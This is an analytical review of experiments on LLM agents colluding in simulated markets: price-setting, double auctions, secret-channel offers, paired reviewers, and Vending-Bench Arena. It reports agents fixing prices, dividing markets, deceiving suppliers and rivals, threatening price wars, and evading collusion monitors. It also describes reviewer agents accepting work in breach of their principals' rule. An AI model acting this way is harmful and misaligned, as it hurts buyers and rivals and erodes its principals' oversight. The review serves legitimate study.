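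In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, so the index was 1 for both, and buyers kept about 73% of the benchmark surplus. The index alone doesn't show collusion, because firms normally specialise in what they make cheaply. But in this market's competitive benchmark, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, for a total profit of 1,444. The agents instead came close to the outcome in which each firm acts as a monopolist in its cheaper product, making 60 units and earning 1,800, and buyers keep 67% of the surplus.

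A firm in this position could make 20 units of its rival's product and earn an extra 200 that round. Staying out makes sense only if the rival would retaliate, so this division fails the test of whether leaving would be profitable even if the other firm kept competing. The agents in the GPT-4.1 run never went back into a market they had left. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood the risk of retaliation. But after 15 rounds, an agent's data no longer contain any of its own sales of the abandoned product, so it may have stopped considering that product.

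The agents also divided the market in a run with costs of 49 and 50, where specialising would barely improve efficiency. Across six models, many divided the products, but only a few cut output enough to hurt buyers. The others took over a product but made more of it than a monopolist would, which a skilled cartel would be unlikely to do.

### How the prompt changes the price

Most of the other experiments use a price-setting market that Calvano and colleagues made standard in 2020. They showed that Q-learning programs, which keep a running estimate of what each price earns in each situation, could learn to charge more than the competitive benchmark without communicating. But the programs needed very long training, so it was unclear whether any company would use them.

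In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replaced them with LLM agents, which need no such training. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit costs $1 to make, and the two products are similar but not identical, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. The competitive benchmark is $1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is $1.92. Each agent sees both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. Nobody tells it the demand formula or that its rival is also a machine.

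Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first then repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the benchmark, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to nearly monopoly profits. The second prompt's reminder about undercutting added no new information, because agents given the first prompt also answered, when asked directly, that lower prices sell more.

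A shopkeeper who wrote either prompt would probably not notice the difference, and asking the model wouldn't help much. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them into a cartel, it answered that it would not.

The agents' notes may help explain why prices stayed high. Of about 88,000 sentences, only 239 mentioned price wars, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents with the profit prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence such as a warning against drastic price cuts, and had the agent choose its price again. The new prices were 3.9 cents higher on average. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but the opposite results suggest that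 the sentences themselves mattered. These effects are small, at less than 5% of a monopolist's markup, so concern about price wars is at most part of the explanation.

Fish and colleagues also estimated how the agents reacted to each other. With the profit prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed in the next round by a cut of about 1 cent, and the effect roughly halved each round after that. With the other prompt, the reaction was about a fifth as large and barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers consider this consistent with punishment, but the punishment would be very mild. If both sellers charge $1.80 and one drops to $1.70 for a single round, the demand formula implies that it earns nearly $3 more than its usual profit of about $33 in that round, then loses only about $1 to the rival's reaction. A seller that knew this would cut its price. The average could still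 hide a sharper reaction to large cuts. Forcing a seller to deviate, as in the electricity study, would reveal it.

Fish and colleagues report similar results when they added noise, made the sellers unequal or used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. They also found similar results in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and the agents gain by bidding low. Purchasing agents bidding for scarce stock might therefore hold down the price without forming a bidding ring.

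### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Real competitors seldom run the same model with the same data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same market to test how much this matters. They built their agents on a mid-sized open model from DeepSeek and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time.

The researchers varied the agents' patience by writing a discount factor into the prompt. Two agents with a factor of 0.95 settled at $1.80, which was 22% above the benchmark. Two agents with a factor of zero, which in effect meant caring only about the current round, settled at the benchmark. A pair with one patient and one impatient agent settled 10% above it.

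When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, the elevation fell to 7%. The authors' model explains this with a small change to the patience condition. If a rival notices cheating only with probability ρ, the minimum discount factor is

δ = (cheating profit − cartel profit) / (cheating profit − cartel profit + ρ × (cartel profit − benchmark profit))

In the battery market, this gives 0.53, as before, when the rival always notices. The figure rises to 0.69 if the rival notices half the time and to 0.85 if it notices a fifth of the time. The experiment roughly matched this. In a typical run, the agent without price data stayed at $1.60. The better-informed agent first tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at $1.55 to take some of the other agent's customers.

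Keppo and colleagues also report that elevation fell from 36% with three patient sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they compared all three results with $1.47, the benchmark for two sellers. Prices fall as sellers are added even if nobody colludes, so the benchmark should fall too. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) puts it at $1.37 for three sellers in the same market, and the same formula gives about $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five.

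| Sellers | Agents' price | Benchmark for that number | Elevation as reported | Elevation over that benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Adding a fourth and fifth seller still helped buyers, but five sellers were not close to competing fully. The 15% figure for five sellers is probably too low, because their prices never settled and the figure uses only the lowest price in the last round. Buyers did worse with three sellers than with two. The three sellers charged $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three, but they may have found it so easily because it is a round number.

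The claim that mixing algorithms breaks up collusion also needs care. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs against each other and then paired one with an LLM agent. The LLM agent kept trying to hold a steady price while the Q-learning program kept changing its own. The two never met the study's standard for convergence, which requires prices within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, but sellers can fail that standard and still overcharge. When the Q-learning program continued learning, the lowest price in the last round averaged 8% above the benchmark, slightly more than for the pair with unequal data. When the program's learning was turned off, the figure was only 2%.

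Pairing models of different sizes did not help buyers. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion settled at an average price of $1.78, although they took more than twice as long to get there as two models of equal size. In a typical run, the larger model held its price steady early on while the smaller one tried different prices and then followed. The larger model later dropped to $1.75 while the smaller one stayed near $1.80. By the demand formula, the larger model then earned about 15% more than the smaller one.

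### Who leads and who gains in mixed markets

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that leading is often less profitable than following. Most of their experiments use a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. A unit costs 0.10 to make, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. Two sellers that ignored the future would charge no more than about 0.13.

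The same model behaved very differently depending on how it was connected to the market. Agents that saw every past price, including their rival's, and named a new price each round kept prices high against copies of themselves, and buyers kept 15% of the surplus. Other agents saw a summary of their own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, wrote out a set of probabilities from which software drew their prices. These agents competed prices down, and buyers kept 95%. When the differences were tested one at a time in the market with differentiated products, hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each cut the price elevation roughly in half, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference.

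When a full-history agent competed with one that worked from summaries and updated every round, the full-history agent usually set a high price and the other priced just below it. When both could see each other's prices, prices settled near the 0.36 ceiling and the summary agent took 66% of the profit. When the summary agent couldn't see its rival's prices, the average price fell to 0.26, but its share of the profit rose to 71%. It had inferred from its own sales that high prices were safe. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", because one agent keeps the price high and the other gets most of the customers.

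The leader does not always lose. In a market where two agents both named single prices, the agent with summaries took 86% of the profit when prices were visible, but the agent with the full history took 75% when its rival couldn't see its prices. With a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, set to reason before answering, the full-history agent took 96% even though prices were visible. Each result comes from a single run of 300 rounds, so it shows that the outcome is possible but not how often it occurs.

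The results did not follow a simple pattern by number of sellers either. Markets with three sellers of mixed types ended at or near the competitive level. Three full-history agents averaged 0.26, while a market of four held the ceiling of 0.36 from round 74 onwards and shared the profit equally. The four-agent result is hard to reconcile with the finding that a fourth seller weakens collusion, but it comes from one run, which is not enough to overturn a finding based on ten.

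When paired with each of four ordinary learning algorithms, summary agents took 71% to 72% of the profit, mostly by undercutting the algorithms. Each pairing had ten runs of 2,000 rounds. Buyers kept 72% to 84% of the surplus, so prices were much lower than in markets with two full-history agents but higher than in markets with two summary agents. A company could therefore have a good reason to adopt an LLM agent even if doing so never raises prices.

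### Collusion or failure to learn

A price above the benchmark could mean that the agents hold back because undercutting would bring retaliation, or that they haven't yet discovered that undercutting pays. The difference matters because better models should correct a failure to learn but might get better at colluding.

Ordinary learning algorithms can easily appear to collude when they are not. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, algorithms that learned only from their own results often took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices. After 2,000 rounds, prices were still high, and an observer might have suspected a cartel. One algorithm, called UCB, was still near the price ceiling after 10 million rounds against a copy of itself. UCB takes no account of its rival's prices, so it cannot deliberately threaten anyone. A likely explanation is that the two copies try the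 same prices at the same time, and so never find out what undercutting would earn.

The best evidence that the high prices did not come from a failure to learn is Keppo and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of pairs. Using the same model and data, pairs told to ignore the future reached the competitive price, while pairs told to value it reached a much higher one. If the model were bad at finding the competitive price, it should have missed it both times. The model also came within 1% of the best price when it had the market to itself.

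The smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini is less reassuring. Two patient agents settled at $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. Each earns only about 7% more at $2.31 than at the competitive benchmark, compared with about 51% more at the monopoly price. Two impatient agents went down to $1.05, where either could have more than tripled its profit in the same round by raising its own price to about $1.33. Patient agents that were told to avoid collusion also ended up at about $1.04. These agents seem to have treated "value the future" as an instruction to set a high price and "avoid collusion" as an instruction to set a very low one.

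Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion", partly because it has a legal meaning. They also say they did not check whether their agents could have done better by changing strategy. Their agents with full price histories wrote about rivals, price wars and holding a price in 94% of their notes, compared with 34% for the agents that updated every 25 rounds. But such notes can be wrong about what led to a price, and the prices alone would fit either explanation.

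Habit, round numbers and a general reluctance to start price wars probably explain much of the LLM agents' high pricing. On balance, a failure to learn does not explain the results by itself, because patience and information about rivals change prices in roughly the way the theory predicts. The results also don't show that the agents have worked out a cartel and enforce it competently. Buyers pay the higher price whatever the cause, and the problem persists with newer models.

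### What these markets leave out

A round has no fixed length, so it is hard to say how quickly collusion would develop in a real market. Keppo and colleagues' pairs of patient agents took 195 rounds to meet the convergence standard, but the last 100 only confirmed that prices had stopped moving apart. The first 95 rounds would take four days if companies changed prices every hour, but nearly two years if they changed them every week. At one round an hour, the power stations' training would have lasted more than 11 years, with demand and costs held constant.

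Firms in all of these markets sell whatever they make at once, so an agent cannot create an artificial shortage by hoarding stock and releasing it later at a higher price. The buyers are formulas that never order early, inflate an order or bargain for a discount. Sellers compete at only one stage of the chain, so no agent can cut off a rival it supplies. The electricity and quantity experiments can still show withholding and market division.

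Most of the agents that kept prices high could see exactly what their rivals charged. That is realistic for a web shop, but a wholesaler usually negotiates its prices in private. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues, hiding prices weakened coordination between similar agents. The findings of high prices therefore probably apply better to goods with public, frequently updated prices than to supply contracts that companies negotiate once a year.

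## Market experiments in which the agents can talk

Hiding prices weakened coordination between agents that couldn't communicate, but agents that can write to one another could share what they charge or propose a price.

### A price floor by the third round

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. They all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and shared a private channel. In round 1, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

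In that first message, the agent proposes a price truce and a division of the market, and notes that all the sellers have the same costs. Equal costs make a price floor easier to agree on because no seller would benefit more than the others from a lower one. Real wholesalers rarely have identical costs or know what their rivals pay.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what everyone charged. Such matching can deter price cuts, but identical sellers in fierce competition would also end up charging the same price, just above 10. Agents built on the same model may also pick the same number by coincidence. In an early version of another experiment in the same post, 18 of 30 agents working on a software project gave their code branch the same name.

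Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were or how the agents reacted to a price cut, and you would need to know both to tell these explanations apart. It also doesn't give the number of games or the sellers' profits. The game shows that agents can propose and agree on a price floor very quickly, but not how often they do or how much buyers lose.

### Sellers who talk, and buyers who bargain

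Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared sellers who could talk to each other with sellers who could not. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each round, a seller could ask a price for one lot and a buyer could bid for one. The market paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

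In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest what to write. In another ten sessions, the sellers could not send messages. A separate LLM read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, and scored it for coordination from 1 (none) to 4 (a lot).

Sellers that could talk had significantly higher coordination scores, and their asking prices moved closer together as the session went on. Their average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 for silent sellers, but they earned less in total, about $451 compared with $613. The sessions varied so much that the differences in price and earnings are both uncertain.

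The lower profit probably came from lost sales. Dividing the total profit by the average profit per lot suggests that the sellers who could talk sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, and those who could not sold roughly 79. If all 150 lots had traded at $90, the sellers would have earned $1,500. These buyers could refuse and wait, unlike the formulas in the silent experiments, so when the sellers held out together, often neither side gave in. Buyers who urgently needed the metal might have done so.

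Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but it is just the midpoint between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. Any price in that range would clear the market, because there are five lots for sale and five buyers who each want one. An average of $90.52 is therefore poor evidence of overcharging. The missing trades are better evidence of harm, since each one cost the buyer and seller a combined $20, but even the silent sellers failed to make about half of their possible trades.

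The coordination scores also need careful interpretation, because agents can discuss a collusive plan without acting on it. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, requires evidence that they acted on the plan. In the auction, the scores and the converging prices both suggest collusion, and together they are more convincing than either alone.

### Pressure from the principal, and oversight

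In further sessions, Agrawal and colleagues added a message in which the seller's chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of the agent's closed trades and would decommission the agent if its margins were not healthy. In other sessions, an LLM overseer scored the sellers' messages for collusion, and the prompt warned that colluding sellers would lose their trading licences. If the overseer gave the top score, the sellers could send only five characters at a time from then on. Some sessions had both the chief executive's message and the overseer.

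| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, pressure and oversight | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Under pressure, sellers had high coordination scores from the start and held out for much higher prices. In round 10 of one session, a seller asked $96.77, urged the others to stay above $96.57 and praised "seller unity", although nobody had sold anything yet.

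But the chief executive's message also changed what the agents were trying to achieve. An agent judged on the average price of its closed trades can do well by selling one lot at $97 and nothing else, without any help from its rivals. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have held their prices up without colluding. The sellers' companies probably didn't benefit, since a wholesaler that judged its sales agent this way could get a high average price but be left with most of its stock unsold.

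Oversight on its own lowered prices and made them less uniform. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate even when a character limit left them little room to write, including one whose whole message was "wait". The same treatment also warned sellers that they could lose their licences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the limit.

When sellers faced both pressure and oversight, prices stayed almost as high as under pressure alone. Agrawal and colleagues infer that the agents put the chief executive's demand ahead of the regulator's warning. A simpler possible explanation is that the overseer read only messages. A seller whose boss grades it on price can hold out for a high price without writing anything suspicious.

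### How a deal develops

The most detailed examples of agents making deals come from an informal source, the LessWrong forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*. Three sellers and three buyers, all LLMs, played eight rounds of a sealed-bid auction, and any agent could message the others.

A deal usually began with one seller suggesting a minimum price and asking the others to agree, and the terms then became more specific. One seller running Grok 4 proposed that it ask 67 while the other two asked 68, which also settled who would sell first. A seller running GPT-4o arranged to take turns with a partner. It would win one trade by asking 70 while the partner asked 71, and the partner would win the next. Buyers in bidding rings take turns in the same way.

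The agents could easily check on each other because they could see past trades. In one game, a seller running Claude Sonnet 4 told the other sellers that together they had pushed the price from 66 to 83 and should hold their asks at 85. It also complained that one seller's aggressive pricing was hurting everyone and suggested a minimum of 80.

The post claims that the agents enforced their price floors. The messages it quotes include a complaint about cheating, but none threatens a price cut or any other punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested punishment directly in a market where sellers set prices without negotiating. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of nine LLM pricing agents that they had prompted but not trained, only GPT-5.2 clearly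 punished the cut. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Agents did punish when their prompts told them to, and a message from a partner might have the same effect.

When sellers in the LessWrong post could not message each other, some made deals with buyers instead, which are not cartels in the usual sense. A seller running Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that the auction would match them first and they would trade at 52. Another seller, running DeepSeek V3, arranged to trade with a buyer below the prices that rival sellers were holding out for. The post counts this as collusion, and rivals do lose sales to such a deal, but a buyer who gets a lower price this way benefits from the undercutting that a sellers' cartel tries to prevent.

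The post's headline figures therefore mix different kinds of conduct. An LLM rated the illegality of each agent's conduct on a scale up to 10, and the share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

The prompt may have contributed to these results. It told each agent to maximise profit, and said that the agent worked "solely as an execution algorithm" and that another system handled risk checks. A model could reasonably conclude that it was not responsible for legal compliance. The post leaves open what would happen if the prompt firmly banned price coordination.

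### Whether agents accept a secret channel

The market researchers gave their agents a channel by default, but Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents choose whether to accept a tool. They offered twelve models either a secret channel to one partner or a secret strategic hint to share with that partner, and told the models that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

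Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer. But when the researchers described the tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. When the researchers added a warning about ethics, none of the eight larger models accepted either tool more than 16% of the time, but three of the four small models still accepted more than half of the offers.

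Without an instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint dropped from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. Its acceptance of the channel fell to 52% when the offer no longer appeared to come from the game's designer. This suggests that some models accepted the channel partly because it appeared to be part of the rules.

A secret channel also requires both agents to agree to it. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret channel, but only 30% of its attempted alliances went ahead, mostly because it chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused.

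Zeng and Rudzicz used a bluffing card game and a resource-sharing game. An agent that accepts an unfair advantage in a game built around lying might behave differently when buying parts for a factory. The acceptance rates are best read as evidence that wording strongly affects whether a model refuses, not as an estimate of how many purchasing agents would join a cartel.

### Deals against the agents' own principals

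Most of these market deals were aimed at buyers or rival traders. But in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, of Stanford and Georgia Tech, studied agents that act against their own principals. Luo, Fu and colleagues reused this experiment and described how it works in *PROVE* (2026).

Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują* describes two agents that each complete a task, such as checking code for bugs, and then review each other's work. They do this ten times and remember the earlier rounds. A reviewer may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of how it was done. The agents can send each other only about 1,000 characters each time, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters, so under the rule the reviewer must reject the work.

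The reward, however, favors accepting work unseen, which breaks the rule. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. The agents in Luo and colleagues' runs got about 87% of their tasks right, so a reviewer could expect an average of 8.7 points for accepting unseen work and 1.3 for rejecting it.

None of Luo and colleagues' agents broke the rule in the first round. An agent typically rejected its partner's work, learned that the work had been correct, wrote itself a note that loosened the rule, and accepted next time. Across the ten models in the original study, both agents accepted work without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs.

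The pairs came to collude in different ways. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash agents negotiated openly in 90% of runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually took the risk first, and the other followed after seeing that it worked. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same conclusion separately, so agents that can talk to each other don't always need to do so to collude.

Most of the approved work was correct, which limits the harm, but in Luo and colleagues' runs with their untrained model, 10.5% of all verdicts approved faulty work. "Collusion" also may not be the right word, because the principal had set a rule that the agents could not satisfy and a reward that punished them for following it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes accepting a summary in place of the log as a reasonable adaptation to such a rule.

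Agents often kept accepting each other's work without the log after the reward stopped, which is harder to excuse. Cahyono told pairs that had already begun approving each other's work that nobody would pay the reward any more, but that the rule still applied. GPT-6-Luna pairs still accepted work without the log 56% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour completely.

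Neither study involved buying or selling, so applying the result to supply chains is an inference. Suppose a distributor's agent must read the full test records before paying for a shipment of battery packs, and the supplier's agent must see a photograph of each damaged pack before refunding it. The files are too large for the agents' communication system, and both companies judge their agents by how many orders close without a dispute. After a few blocked orders, each agent might start accepting the other's claims without the files. Both agents' scores would improve, but the distributor would be paying for batteries that may be faulty, and the supplier would be refunding damage that may never have happened.

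The comparison is limited because the paired reviewers shared one reward, while a buyer and a seller want different prices. A side deal like this is more likely when both principals reward their agents for closing orders than when each rewards its agent for getting a good price.

### What a message adds

Agents that can talk can propose a price, which silent agents would have to find by trial and error. This probably explains why Anthropic's agents had a price floor by round 3, while Keppo and colleagues' silent pairs took about 95 rounds to settle, although the two games differ too much for an exact comparison. Messages also let agents agree on more complicated terms. It's hard to see how two sellers could begin taking turns to win, with prices one dollar apart, unless one of them suggested it.

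Agents could also use messages to tell each other prices they cannot see, but neither auction tested this because both showed the agents past trades. In a private supply contract, a seller could promise its rivals a high price and secretly offer the buyer a discount. Agents might not believe each other's price reports, which would make a cartel that depended on those reports fragile.

Talking doesn't make a promise binding. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but all do badly if everyone cheats. The agents could communicate, yet they all ended up cheating at the same time. On the other hand, the sellers in the double auction knew when trading would end, and an agent that reasoned backwards from the last round would not have formed a cartel. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites an experiment by Fonseca and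 Normann (2012) in which people who could talk also kept colluding where this reasoning rules it out. Thirty rounds is also a short time for trust to build or break down, compared with simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena, where agents deal with each other by email over a simulated year.

The prompts make it hard to say how often any of this would happen in a real company. They set profit as the agents' goal, and most didn't require agents to obey competition law. Agents usually faced no penalty for fixing prices, whereas a real company could face fines and lawsuits.

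A penalty may not be enough to stop agents from accepting work without the log. Cahyono deducted 10 points each time they did so, but kept the reward in place. Rejecting the work then earned more points unless it was certain to be correct. But when agents got no explanation for the lost points, pairs of the three models still accepted each other's work 66%, 98% and 100% of the time. When a message named the violation, the rate fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but stayed above 80% for the other two.

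Penalties worked better in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) than in Cahyono's experiment. Garra's agents set prices in a market where they could not talk to each other. A warning in the prompt lowered prices only partly, but deducting the damages that a colluding seller could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive benchmark. Cahyono's agents may have responded less because they already had a record of approving each other's work when the penalty began. If so, agents may continue a side deal even after their company discovers it and penalises them.

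## Year-long business simulations in which agents supply their rivals

The AI testing company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Unlike in most of the market experiments, an agent here can run out of stock or come to depend on a competitor for its goods.

### How the Arena works

The Arena is a multiplayer version of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a solo test in which an agent starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, and moves the goods they deliver from storage into the machine. Sales depend on prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some wholesalers quote unreasonable prices or try to change a deal after making it, and even good ones may deliver late or go out of business. The machine's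 site costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In the Arena, each agent has its own machine at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but each agent's score depends only on its own final balance. Inc. Russia reports that in a July 2026 round, the agents knew they were writing to other AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that customers almost always choose the cheapest option. A small price cut can therefore win nearly all the sales of a product, as in the harsher of Bichler and colleagues' two markets.

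The published prompt for the solo test tells the agent that its "primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance". It also says that nothing else will count, so stock left over at the end of the year is worthless. The headline of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds the words "at all costs". Instructions like these push an agent strongly towards profit, though nobody told it to fix prices.

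In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes the project he co-founded as a test of whether an agent can keep making coherent decisions over a long period. Andon Labs did not set out to study cartels, and its staff discovered the collusion when they read what the agents had written.

### Selling stock to a rival

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against the older Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude World recounts that GPT-5.2 ran out of stock. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 sold KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup to competitors that badly needed stock. This is ordinary hard bargaining, and the buyers presumably paid because an empty vending machine would have cost them more.

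Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. This is closer to exclusion, because a rival that pays more for its stock has to charge more or earn less. It wasn't collusion, because the rivals were victims rather than partners. If the bad advice left GPT-5.2 without enough cash to restock, the chocolate sale would be manipulative arbitrage, since Opus 4.6 would have profited from a shortage it helped to cause. That conclusion would require evidence that the two events were connected.

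An agent can also become its rivals' supplier by being better at buying. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. If one agent pays $1 for a drink and its neighbour pays $2, the first can resell the drink to the second for $1.50, and both gain. Distributors make money in much the same way, and there is nothing wrong with it as long as the low price was obtained honestly. Opus 4.6 sometimes obtained its low prices dishonestly. It got a 40% discount from one supplier after claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had also been buying from the supplier's competitors.

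An agent that buys stock at lower prices may exploit a rival that comes to rely on it for supplies. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, planned to do this in a June test. It planned to make a competitor a regular wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and wrote that it saw a chance of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A plan to gain that kind of power over a rival is a plan for exclusion, and it would become collusion if the rival agreed to keep its prices up in return for supplies. The plan in the agent's notes is not evidence that the competitor ever became dependent.

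According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 started a wholesale business that nobody had asked it to run, and in July it offered competing operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Inc. Russia reports that the model also threatened a price war against those who refused.

A bulk discount is normal because one large order costs less to handle than ten small ones, but that saving has nothing to do with the condition on retail prices. The condition is resale price maintenance. Opus 5 was also selling from a machine beside its customer's, so it was proposing collusion, since the condition would have stopped the two from competing on price. The threat of a price war made the proposal coercive as well, but a rival that gave in would still have agreed to a price that buyers had to pay.

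An agent in the Arena probably has only a weak hold over a rival, because the rival can look for another wholesaler. The hold lasts while the rival's machine is empty or the rival can't negotiate a better price elsewhere. A factory that needs a particular battery pack and has only one approved source for it would have much less choice. The Arena may therefore understate what an agent could do with control of a scarce part, but still give a fair idea of what some agents would try.

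### Why the price agreements kept failing

Most of the agents' deals were about retail prices. In the February game, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into an explicit price-fixing agreement, with standard items at $2.50 and water at $3.00. It wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

In the July round, Opus 5 played six games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in every game, but Sol started the first one. According to Inc. Russia, Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then demanded that the simulated management fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

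The arithmetic makes Sol's cheating easy to understand. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and split evenly between machines with equal prices. At $2.15, each agent sells ten bottles a day for a profit of $6.50. By cutting its price by a penny, Sol could sell all 30 and make $19.20. If its rivals then only match the new price, each agent again sells ten bottles, for a profit of $6.40. Sol has gained $12.70 and now loses ten cents a day, so the rivals' response would take 127 days to cancel out the gain from one day's cheating.

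Impatience doesn't explain this. The agents could change prices daily, and an agent judged on its balance after a year has little reason to prefer a dollar today to a dollar next month, except that it may need cash for stock. By the patience condition, a cartel of three should have been sustainable for most of the year. It needed a punishment severe enough to cancel the gain from cheating, and matching a one-penny cut is far too mild. Towards the end, even a severe punishment would have stopped deterring cheating, because the agents knew when the simulation would end and that they had to sell their stock by then.

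Opus 5 also made agreements it never meant to keep. It tried to divide the market by product category and negotiated minimum prices while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. After dropping one deal with Kimi K3, it kept that quiet for a week. TechFeed reports that both rivals were charging less than Kimi K3 throughout.

Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. A fair comparison of their trustworthiness would also require knowing how many truces each made, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break.

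A betrayed agent could not get help either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got an automatic reply saying management had received the report and might or might not act on it. Management never acted. Real companies are in a similar position, since they can't ask a court to enforce a price-fixing agreement.

The agents may also have been unclear about what winning meant. Andon's scoring rewards a high balance regardless of what the others earn, but TechRepublic describes the mission as making more money than the other models. In a contest for first place, a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally does not improve anyone's rank, but joining one to betray it makes sense. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, by thezvi, quotes Andon Labs calling Opus 4.6 "incredibly motivated to win", so the agents may have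 been playing for rank as well as money.

Some agreements did last, at least for a while. In May, Opus 4.8 accepted a rival's proposal and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly", though its own word is not the best evidence of that. It also backed its agreements with threats, telling one competitor that it and a partner had deeper reserves and that the competitor "would bleed out first" in a price war. Few of the pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested punished a price cut without being told to, so Opus 4.8 was unusual in thinking of a punishment by itself, although making a threat is easier than carrying it out.

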